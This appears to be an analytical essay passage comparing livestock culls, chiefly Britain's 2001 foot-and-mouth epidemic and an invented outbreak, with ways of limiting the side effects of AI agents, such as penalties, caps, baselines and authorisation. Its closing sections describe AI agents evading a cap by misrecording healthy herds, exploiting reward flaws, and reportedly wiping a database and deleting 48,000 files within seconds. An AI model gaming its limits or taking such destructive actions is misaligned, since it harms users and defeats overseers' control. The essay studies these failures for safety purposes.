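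The National Audit Office puts the revenue lost by tourism and its suppliers at £4.5 billion to £5.4 billion. Much of that money went to other British businesses, since many people who cancelled a week in Cumbria went to a market town or the sea instead. The Treasury estimated the net loss to the economy at less than £2 billion. The larger figure therefore overstates the damage to the country, but not the damage to guesthouse owners who had no bookings.

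A smaller cull might not have helped that owner much. Closed paths and pictures of burning cattle kept visitors away. The government could have killed the same animals while leaving most paths open. The Independent reported that the Commons public accounts committee later criticised the ministry for contingency plans that covered only agriculture.

#### Animals nobody could move

The suffering of healthy animals under a movement ban was easier to foresee. Dutch officials had killed millions of pigs because of such suffering during the 1997–98 epidemic, which Anderson lists among the warnings that British officials did not act on. The British officials opened their welfare disposal scheme four weeks after the national ban began.

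The scheme collected animals only once officials had somewhere to kill them and dispose of the carcasses, and infected herds had priority. At first it could use only one rendering plant, which boils carcasses down. By mid-May about 335,000 registered animals were still waiting. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, told the auditors that in normal times it would have prosecuted over the suffering on some farms. The scheme cost £164 million to run, on top of the payments to farmers.

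#### Pyres and burial pits

A public body was responsible for monitoring how carcasses affected their surroundings, though none had that job for hotel bookings. From mid-March the Environment Agency assessed the risk to groundwater before each disposal, usually within three hours. By early April more than 200,000 carcasses were awaiting disposal. Over the epidemic, teams burned about 29% of the carcasses and buried 18%, and most of the rest went to rendering plants and landfill.

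At Eppynt in Wales, liquid seeped from a mass grave, and teams dug up 18,000 carcasses and burned them. A pit at Ash Moor in Devon was not ready until it was no longer needed. By March 2002 the government had spent £79 million on mass burial sites, some of which would need monitoring for 15 years.

The measured damage was nevertheless modest. England and Wales had more than 200 reports of water pollution, but only four were serious, and the agency expected no lasting effects. Monitors around the six largest pyres found no breach of air quality standards. The agency's checks probably helped, because they steered teams away from the worst sites. They could not limit the pyres' effect on tourism, which was outside the agency's remit.

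### What the health records did not show

During the epidemic and in the months after it, local helplines and support groups in north Cumbria could hardly keep up with the calls. Health services there recorded no significant rise in demand, and some people concluded from this that the epidemic had done little harm to health.

Mort, Convery and colleagues (2005) looked into this contradiction in *Psychosocial effects of the 2001 UK foot and mouth disease epidemic*. They recruited 54 people, including farmers, vets, slaughtermen, small business owners, health workers and people living near disposal sites. All but three kept a weekly diary for 18 months, producing 3,071 entries in total. The researchers also held 72 interviews. They asked the diarists about health and quality of life but not about the epidemic, so that people would mention it only if it was on their minds.

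Culling was often distressing for the people who carried it out or lived with it. A farm worker who had hired himself out as a slaughterman wrote a year later that the day he went away to kill animals stuck in his mind more than his wedding anniversary. A government field officer had thought of jumping off a pier. One farmer waited a week for lorries to take away the dead animals, while a wall cracked under the weight of cows piled against it in view of the neighbours. A primary school teacher said that children found their silent farms spooky.

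Little of this distress reached the records. A nurse explained that comforting people had become part of every home visit, so nobody wrote it down as counselling. Many people were also distressed but had no condition that a doctor would diagnose and treat.

Mort and colleagues chose their diarists to represent different kinds of experience, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common trauma was. It also began after the worst months and had no comparison group. But *Factors influencing psychological distress during a disease epidemic* notes that surveys also found more psychological distress among farmers in badly infected areas. In the spring of 2001, doctors writing in the British Medical Journal were already warning of anxiety and suicide.

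Farmers in Cyprus described similar losses during the outbreak of 2026. Cyprus Mail's *I come and sit in an empty farm every day* (2026) reports that Sotiris Kadis, who lost more than 1,000 animals, still drives to his farm each day, unlocks the gates and sits for a while among the empty pens. The official count of animals killed includes his sheep, and compensation can pay for them, but neither accounts for the routine he lost with them.

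### How the animals died

In 2001 the ministry published daily figures on its progress towards the 24-hour slaughter target, but it had no comparable figure for how well the animals were killed. Many slaughtermen earned a fixed sum per animal, which rewarded them for hurrying. At one large site where they earned a daily wage instead, RSPCA staff saw orderly and careful work.

The RSPCA investigated more than 90 reports of improper killing. It said that one temporary inspector might have to supervise ten sites at once, and that a significant number of animals had regained consciousness after stunning. The carcasses were usually gone by the time its officers arrived, so the evidence for a prosecution was gone too. The ministry replied that qualified vets supervised the slaughter and that it retrained or dismissed slaughtermen whose work was inadequate.

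The American response to bird flu shows more clearly how killing flocks quickly can make the birds suffer more. After the epidemic of 2014–15, the US Department of Agriculture set a goal of killing infected flocks within 24 hours. It also allowed a method called ventilation shutdown when other methods would take too long. Workers close the air inlets and switch off the fans, and body heat warms the barn until the birds die of heatstroke. Because this can take hours and may leave survivors, workers now usually add heaters or carbon dioxide, which is called ventilation shutdown plus.

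Its defenders point out that a single barn may hold more than 100,000 hens in stacked cages. Firefighting foam, which suffocates birds kept on a floor, does not easily reach the upper tiers. Gas may be scarce when many farms need it at once, and catching hens by hand is slow and exposes workers to the virus. Birds left alive would also suffer, since most infected hens die of the disease within days.

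Opponents, including many American veterinarians, reply that heatstroke is a painful death and that the birds may be conscious for much of it. Researchers can measure how long hens take to die in a test chamber and watch them pant and grow agitated, but they cannot easily tell how much each bird feels, or for how long.

The American Veterinary Medical Association's 2019 guidelines put ventilation shutdown alone in their lowest class, "not recommended", but permit it with added heat or carbon dioxide in "constrained circumstances". Under WOAH's stricter code, a method that does not make an animal unconscious at once should cause as little distress as possible until it does. It is hard to see how slow overheating meets that standard when gas is available.

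The exception for constrained circumstances is also too easy to satisfy. A company knows how many hens its barn holds years before any outbreak. If it installs no equipment to kill them more quickly, its circumstances will be constrained in every outbreak. Before a farm brings in its birds, regulators could instead require it to have a workable plan for killing the flock.

### Too little weight, or none

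The harms differ in how easily someone could have foreseen or measured them, and in whether anyone had a duty to do so:

| Harm | Foreseeable? | Measurable? | Whose duty to count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cattle TB near badger culls | Its size was hard to predict | Yes, with a control group | The trial's scientists |
| Lost tourism in 2001 | Yes, officials saw it within a week | Yes | Nobody's at first; a task force from mid-March |
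| Trapped animals | Yes, after the Dutch epidemic | Numbers yes, suffering only partly | The agriculture ministry |
| Polluted water and smoke | Yes | Yes | The Environment Agency and other monitors |
| Trauma | Yes, doctors warned of it | Only by asking people | Nobody's during the epidemic |
| Suffering of overheated hens | Yes | Time to death yes, pain only partly | Officials and vets who approve the method |

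People foresaw most of these harms, so this evidence only partly supports the view that nobody can list them in advance. Hoteliers, doctors, animal charities and water engineers could together have written most of the list for 2001 in an afternoon, but most of them had no say when the ministry made its plans.

Designers can more easily correct an AI system that gives a harm too little weight than one that leaves the harm out of its measure altogether. Suppose an agent advises on closing footpaths, and closure would save farmers £2 million but cost tourism £50 million. If the agent counts tourism losses at 1% of their value, they come to £0.5 million and it recommends closure. Its designers can see the £50 million in the calculation and raise the weight, and any weight above 4% reverses the advice. If the calculation omits tourism, they have no such weight to raise. They might even give farm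 losses more weight as a precaution, which would strengthen the case for closure.

The agent in the chemical plant made the first kind of mistake, because its measure included poison but gave it the same weight per kilogram as oxygen. The robot that walked through the vase made the second kind. A missing harm can also grow as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent has a reason to move damage where nobody counts it, just as a factory charged only for its chimney emissions may start pouring waste into the river.

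Records kept for one purpose can leave out a harm without anyone deciding to ignore it. The official records for 2001 missed many newborn lambs and calves because the database was used to pay compensation, and a lamb's value was included in its mother's. An AI agent that used those records to keep the number of deaths down would have had no reason to spare the unrecorded animals.

Penalising an agent for every large change would catch some harms that its designers forgot, such as a collapse in hotel bookings, provided that the agent measured bookings. It would have missed the trauma in north Cumbria if the agent had relied on health service records.

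## One cull decided under each kind of limit

A ministry that counts every harm still has to decide how to limit the killing, and the kind of limit it chooses can change which animals die. This section uses an invented outbreak, with invented numbers, to show the differences.

An infected farm has four healthy neighbours, and each of the five farms keeps 100 animals. If the disease escapes from this group, 1,500 more animals die elsewhere. It is certain to escape if officials do nothing. If they kill only the infected herd, the chance of escape is 0.4, and each neighbouring herd they also kill lowers it by 0.075 on average. If they instead kill the infected herd and vaccinate the neighbouring herds, the chance of escape is 0.15. In this simplified example, the infected herd dies whatever officials do, and the neighbours' animals survive unless officials kill them.

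If officials kill *k* neighbouring herds, the expected number of deaths is

100 + 100k + 1,500 × (0.4 − 0.075k) = 700 − 12.5k

| Option | Healthy animals killed | Chance of escape | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Kill the infected herd only | 0 | 0.4 | 700 |
| Also kill two neighbouring herds | 200 | 0.25 | 675 |
| Also kill all four | 400 | 0.1 | 650 |
| Kill the infected herd, vaccinate the neighbours | 0 | 0.15 | 325 |

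Without a vaccine, an agent whose only goal was to minimise deaths would kill all four neighbouring herds, because culling each herd kills 100 animals and prevents 112.5 deaths elsewhere on average.

### How little it takes to change the answer

The case for killing a neighbouring herd rests on a margin of 12.5 animals. If killing all four herds still leaves a 0.1 chance of escape, sparing them is better when the chance of escape without the cull is below about 0.367, rather than 0.4, or when an escape would kill fewer than about 1,333 animals. Nobody could estimate either number that closely in the first week of an outbreak.

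Larger models have similar thresholds. Tildesley and colleagues varied how readily the virus passed between farms in their simulations of Britain. At low transmission rates, it was best to kill animals only on infected farms and on farms classed as dangerous contacts. Above a critical rate, the best policy switched to culling every neighbouring farm.

However, killing the neighbours needlessly would lose at most 400 animals, while sparing them could lose 950 if the disease turned out to be certain to escape without the wider cull. The expected number of deaths still depends only on the best estimate of the risk, but an official willing to accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid a disaster has a reason to kill the neighbours even if that estimate is a little below 0.367.

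Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, made a comparable calculation with a model of all British livestock farms. They costed four culls under three assumptions about how far the virus travels, counting only the value of the cattle and sheep lost. The figures are in millions of pounds:

| Spread between farms | Infected farms only | Plus dangerous contacts | Plus contacts and neighbours | Plus contacts and a 3 km ring |
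|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly short distances | 84.5 | 55.1 | 81.7 | 259.8 |
| As in 2001 | 5,129.3 | 1,901.3 | 1,162.2 | 2,537.7 |
| Often long distances | 284.1 | 221.1 | about 378 | 381.7 |

The published figure for the neighbour cull in the last row is 221.1, the same as for dangerous contacts, but the averages Shea and colleagues report imply about 378. With that correction, the smaller cull of dangerous contacts is cheapest under two of the three assumptions. The neighbour cull still has the lowest average cost if all three are equally likely, because it saves so much if the virus spreads as it did in 2001. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely officials consider a repeat of 2001.

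The ranking of the options may be more stable than the forecasts it is based on. In *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018) refitted a model every week to the data then available from the outbreaks in Britain in 2001 and in Miyazaki, Japan, in 2010. With one week of British data, the model's forecasts for vaccination were ten times larger than with data from the whole epidemic. But by the fifth week it ranked the options in the same order as it did with all the data, and for Miyazaki it identified the best three by the second week.

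This is reassuring about early data but less so about models, since a mistake in the model's structure would affect both the early and late rankings. The fifth week was also late for Britain, because the contiguous cull was starting by then. In early March, the available data had made a cull of infected farms and dangerous contacts look nearly as good as the best options, but the complete data showed it doing much worse.

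#### What the lost trade is worth

In the invented case, vaccination leads to 325 expected deaths, half as many as the full cull. But keeping vaccinated animals may delay the country's return to disease-free status. If the ministry values the lost trade at 400 animals, vaccination counts as the equivalent of 725 deaths, which is worse than killing all four neighbouring herds or killing only the infected one, even though the vaccine works just as well.

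Researchers who model real outbreaks expect the same reversal. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* suggests that a government trying to shorten an epidemic will probably prefer severe culling, while one trying to kill fewer animals may prefer mass vaccination. In a French simulation, *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions*, the best strategy depended mainly on whether the government, the food industry or the public was judging it, and little on the decision-makers' attitude to risk. Vaccination was best for all three groups when one decision covered the whole country, but their best strategies differed when each region chose for itself.

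So whoever sets the number of animals that the lost trade is worth largely decides between vaccination and culling. In the invented case, any value above 325 animals favours the full cull. Ministers could publish their figure before an outbreak, so that exporters and livestock owners have time to dispute it.

### Penalties and caps

Suppose there is no vaccine, and the agent incurs a penalty for each healthy animal it kills. Killing a neighbouring herd saves the agent 12.5 in losses. If the penalty is 0.1 deaths, killing the herd also adds 10, so the agent kills all four herds. If the penalty is 0.15, it adds 15, so the agent spares all four. The agent's choice switches at 0.125, and no penalty reliably makes it kill exactly two herds, which is the exception Weitzman noted.

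A designer who tests penalties one by one could easily miss the switch, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. Reducing the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the number of healthy animals killed from 0 to 400. The jump is sharp because the agent assigns the same risk to all four neighbours. If its risk estimates differed, raising the penalty would spare the safest herd first.

A cap gives the ministry direct control over how many healthy animals the agent may kill. With a cap of 300, the agent kills exactly 300, because killing each further herd still lowers the total deaths it expects. Expected deaths are then 662.5, only 12.5 more than without the cap. If the danger was much smaller than officials thought, the cap reduces the needless killing from 400 animals to 300. But the agent uses the whole allowance whether or not the killing is worthwhile, so if the ministry chooses 300 carelessly,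 the agent still kills three herds.

*Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks* (Seibel, Meadows and colleagues, 2024) simulates a limit that depends more directly on how the disease spreads. Officials aim for a target density of farms in a ring around an infected one, rather than emptying every farm in the ring, so some farms may escape the cull. This rule would allow more killing in crowded districts, where the virus can reach more farms.

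### Comparing the cull with doing nothing

An impact measure can also compare the result with what would have happened without the agent, which here is 1,600 deaths. When inaction would be this disastrous, almost any action looks harmless by comparison. If the penalty applies only to deaths above 1,600, none of the options in the table incurs one. An agent optimising for speed could even kill all four neighbouring herds and another 900 healthy animals without penalty, as long as the expected total stayed below 1,600.

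Penalising any difference from 1,600, up or down, produces the opposite problem:

| Option | Expected deaths | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,600 | 0 |
| Kill the infected herd only | 700 | 900 |
| Kill all five herds | 650 | 950 |
| Kill the infected herd, vaccinate the neighbours | 325 | 1,275 |

Vaccination gets the worst score because it saves the most animals. No choice of penalty weight fixes this if the agent's goal is to minimise deaths. The agent acts as it would without the penalty if the weight is below 1, and does nothing and lets the disease escape if it is above 1.

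The result also depends on when the designer adds up the deaths. If the measure compares each group of animals separately, the full cull scores 1,750, because it kills 400 neighbouring animals that would have lived and saves an expected 1,350 elsewhere. Vaccination still scores 1,275. The full cull now scores worst, which is closer to what most people would think, but the measure still penalises saving an animal as much as killing one. Designing relative reachability and AUP involved the same choice about whether to penalise gains.

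### What a judge or an authorisation would allow

A judge applying the proportionality test would compare the full cull with milder measures. Vaccination leaves a 0.15 chance of escape and the full cull leaves 0.1, so officials could argue that vaccination doesn't protect other farms equally well, and the cull might pass the necessity step. It would be less likely to pass the final step, which weighs harm against benefit, because compared with vaccination, the cull kills 400 healthy animals to prevent an expected 75 deaths elsewhere.

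If the judge also accepts that lost trade is worth 400 animals, the benefit rises to 475 and the cull becomes defensible. The Canadian courts gave weight to trade in the ostrich case. Under the lenient standard of the *Jippes* case, a judge would probably uphold either policy, so the law might not settle the choice.

A parliament or a user could instead authorise the agent to kill only the infected herd. With no vaccine, expected deaths are then 700, 50 more than under the full cull. It may be reasonable to accept those extra deaths so that the agent never kills a healthy herd without permission. If the agent is also authorised to vaccinate, expected deaths fall to 325.

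Permission to kill "exposed" herds would be harder to apply. *Task Success Is Not Enough* points out that whether an agent causes collateral damage depends on the situation as well as the wording of its instructions. The same order might cover no neighbouring herds in one outbreak and all four in another, so someone has to take the time to find out which animals the virus could have reached.

### Sending a vet first

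The figure of 0.075 per herd is an average, and the herds may differ widely. Suppose one neighbour carries all the risk that a cull could remove, perhaps because its cattle shared a water trough with the infected herd. If a vet can identify that farm, officials kill only its herd and the infected one, and the chance of escape falls to 0.1. Expected deaths are 200 + 150 = 350, compared with 650 if officials kill all five herds immediately.

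The inspection may let the virus spread in the meantime. If the delay raises the chance of escape by *d*, expected deaths are

350 + 1,500d

Inspecting first is better if the delay adds less than 0.2 to the chance of escape. Expected deaths are 425 if it adds 0.05 and 725 if it adds 0.25. Vaccination would still do slightly better than a perfect, instant inspection, unless lost trade counts for more than 25 animals.

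The vet can also be wrong fairly often. A random choice of neighbour would be right a quarter of the time. If the inspection causes no delay and officials kill only the herd the vet picks, the vet has to be right just over a third of the time to do better than the full cull. If the delay adds 0.1, the vet has to be right more than two thirds of the time. Honhold and colleagues studied vets in Cumbria who had a similar task and did it well when cases were few.

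Knowing which farm is dangerous saves more animals here than knowing the average danger precisely. Suppose the chance of escape after killing only the infected herd is either 0.3 or 0.5, both equally likely. Learning which is true before acting would save 50 animals on average, because officials would spare the neighbours if it was 0.3. Finding the risky farm saves 300. Probert and colleagues similarly found that, in real outbreaks, better information about where the infected farms were improved the comparison of policies more than better estimates of transmission did. The two are connected, though, because modellers need transmission estimates to work out where undetected infections are likely to be.

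Information loses value quickly if it comes late. Shea and colleagues calculated that if their three assumptions about spread were equally likely, knowing the right one from the start would save £61.2 million on average, but learning it a month into the epidemic would save only £20.1 million. If officials already thought spread like that of 2001 was twice as likely as either alternative, the same delay would cut the saving from £45.9 million to less than £1 million.

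The chance to learn can still change what officials should do first. With the three assumptions equally likely, the neighbour cull was best if officials had to keep one policy throughout. If they could change policy after a month, starting with the smaller cull of dangerous contacts was best. This makes sense because officials can widen a cull later but cannot reverse it. The calculation assumes that officials can identify the right model after a month of monitoring and that switching costs nothing, so it probably overstates the benefit of waiting.

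In October 2026 Namibia's agriculture minister, Inge Zaamwani, told the National Assembly that culling for foot-and-mouth works best within 24 to 48 hours of detection. According to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), that period passed while officials were sending out the notices the law required. The government was seven days past the 48-hour mark when it chose to cordon off the area and vaccinate instead. The cattle were spared because it was too late, although nobody had shown that killing them would be disproportionate. A country that wants both legal notice and the option of a fast cull has to make the notice period shorter than two days.

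### Where governments and AI systems differ

The invented case treats a ministry and a computer program as the same kind of decision-maker, which hides several differences between them but makes the limits easier to compare.

Each neighbouring herd killed in a cull lowers the risk, so officials without a vaccine have to sacrifice some animals to protect others. The side effects that worry AI researchers usually contribute nothing to the task. In the cases of harmful success that *VeriHarm-Bench* describes, a more careful agent could often do the same job without the damage. A cull is more like a program that has to delete some healthy files to be sure of removing a virus. A rule that limits useful harm may therefore be far too permissive for an agent that doesn't need to do any harm.

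#### Who answers for the harm

Ministers may have to defend a cull in parliament, in court and at the next election. *Mass farmer demo as NI minister defends emergency cattle cull* (Clarke, 2026) reports on a large protest after Northern Ireland's agriculture department destroyed 51 cattle. That November, after an independent review of a controversial cull, the department said it would overhaul its procedures (Dunn, 2026, *Daera to overhaul livestock culling procedures after review*). Governments may also have to answer for doing too little. In July 2026 South Africa's government settled a lawsuit over its slow response to foot-and-mouth (The Pig Site, 2026, *South Africa opens FMD vaccination to private sector*).

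The threat of losing an election does not deter a program. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, explains that bonuses and fines work on people because people have interests of their own. An AI agent may have none, and giving it some could create the conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent. Threatening punishment also would not make an AI agent more competent. The study adds that AI agents often do harm because they can't handle an unfamiliar task, whereas human agents often do it through disloyalty.

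*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) presents this difference as an advantage. A well-aligned system would pursue its objectives because training had made them its own, so nobody would need to reward or punish it. This is an advantage only if the objectives are right. An agent sincerely devoted to minimising deaths would still kill all four neighbouring herds because of an estimate of 0.4.

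Others think institutions remain the right model for AI. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that people should govern AI systems as they have long governed self-interested agents, with boundaries, rules and feedback, and should expect to keep correcting mistakes. That could work even if punishment doesn't deter the system, provided the institutions act on its developers and users. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) likewise argues that responsibility for decisions involving AI must lie entirely with people. A fine can then lead a company to change its system, but only after the system has done the damage.

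#### Gaps in the measure

An agent could get around a cap on the number of healthy animals that slaughter teams kill by recording healthy herds as suspected cases, or by banning movements until animals died in overcrowded pens. A ministry could do the same, and farmers in 2001 found ways to profit from badly designed payments. But a ministry would need vets and clerks to carry out the scheme, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist.

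An AI agent may find the gap just by searching for the best score. *Governing AI Agents* cites research in which more capable agents often exploited flaws in their reward, scoring higher than less capable agents but doing worse at what the designers wanted. A cap that has worked for officials might therefore fail with a strong optimiser given the same instructions.

#### Seconds instead of days

Slaughter teams need hours or days to clear a farm, so a vet or a judge has at least some chance to intervene. Software can do its damage too quickly for any supervisor to step in reliably. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent took nine seconds. Another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

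The comparison with epidemics also makes asking first seem more harmful than it usually is for software. Files on a disk don't infect one another while an agent waits for an answer, unless the agent is fighting a live computer virus.

#### Which cases people know about

Only a few culls have left detailed evidence of how officials decided, and most of these are well known because something went wrong or somebody objected. Britain's 2001 cull and the Danish mink cull both led to official inquiries, and the ostrich cull led to a series of court rulings. A cull that ended an outbreak quickly and with little protest is less likely to leave such a record. These cases are therefore good evidence of how a limit can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

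The evidence on AI agents has the same weakness. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from 44 real cases in public English-language sources, and warns that they may reflect which failures people document and share. A company whose agent stopped and asked at the right moment has little reason to report it. To estimate how often each kind of limit works, researchers would need complete records from ordinary outbreaks and office work, including days when nothing went wrong.
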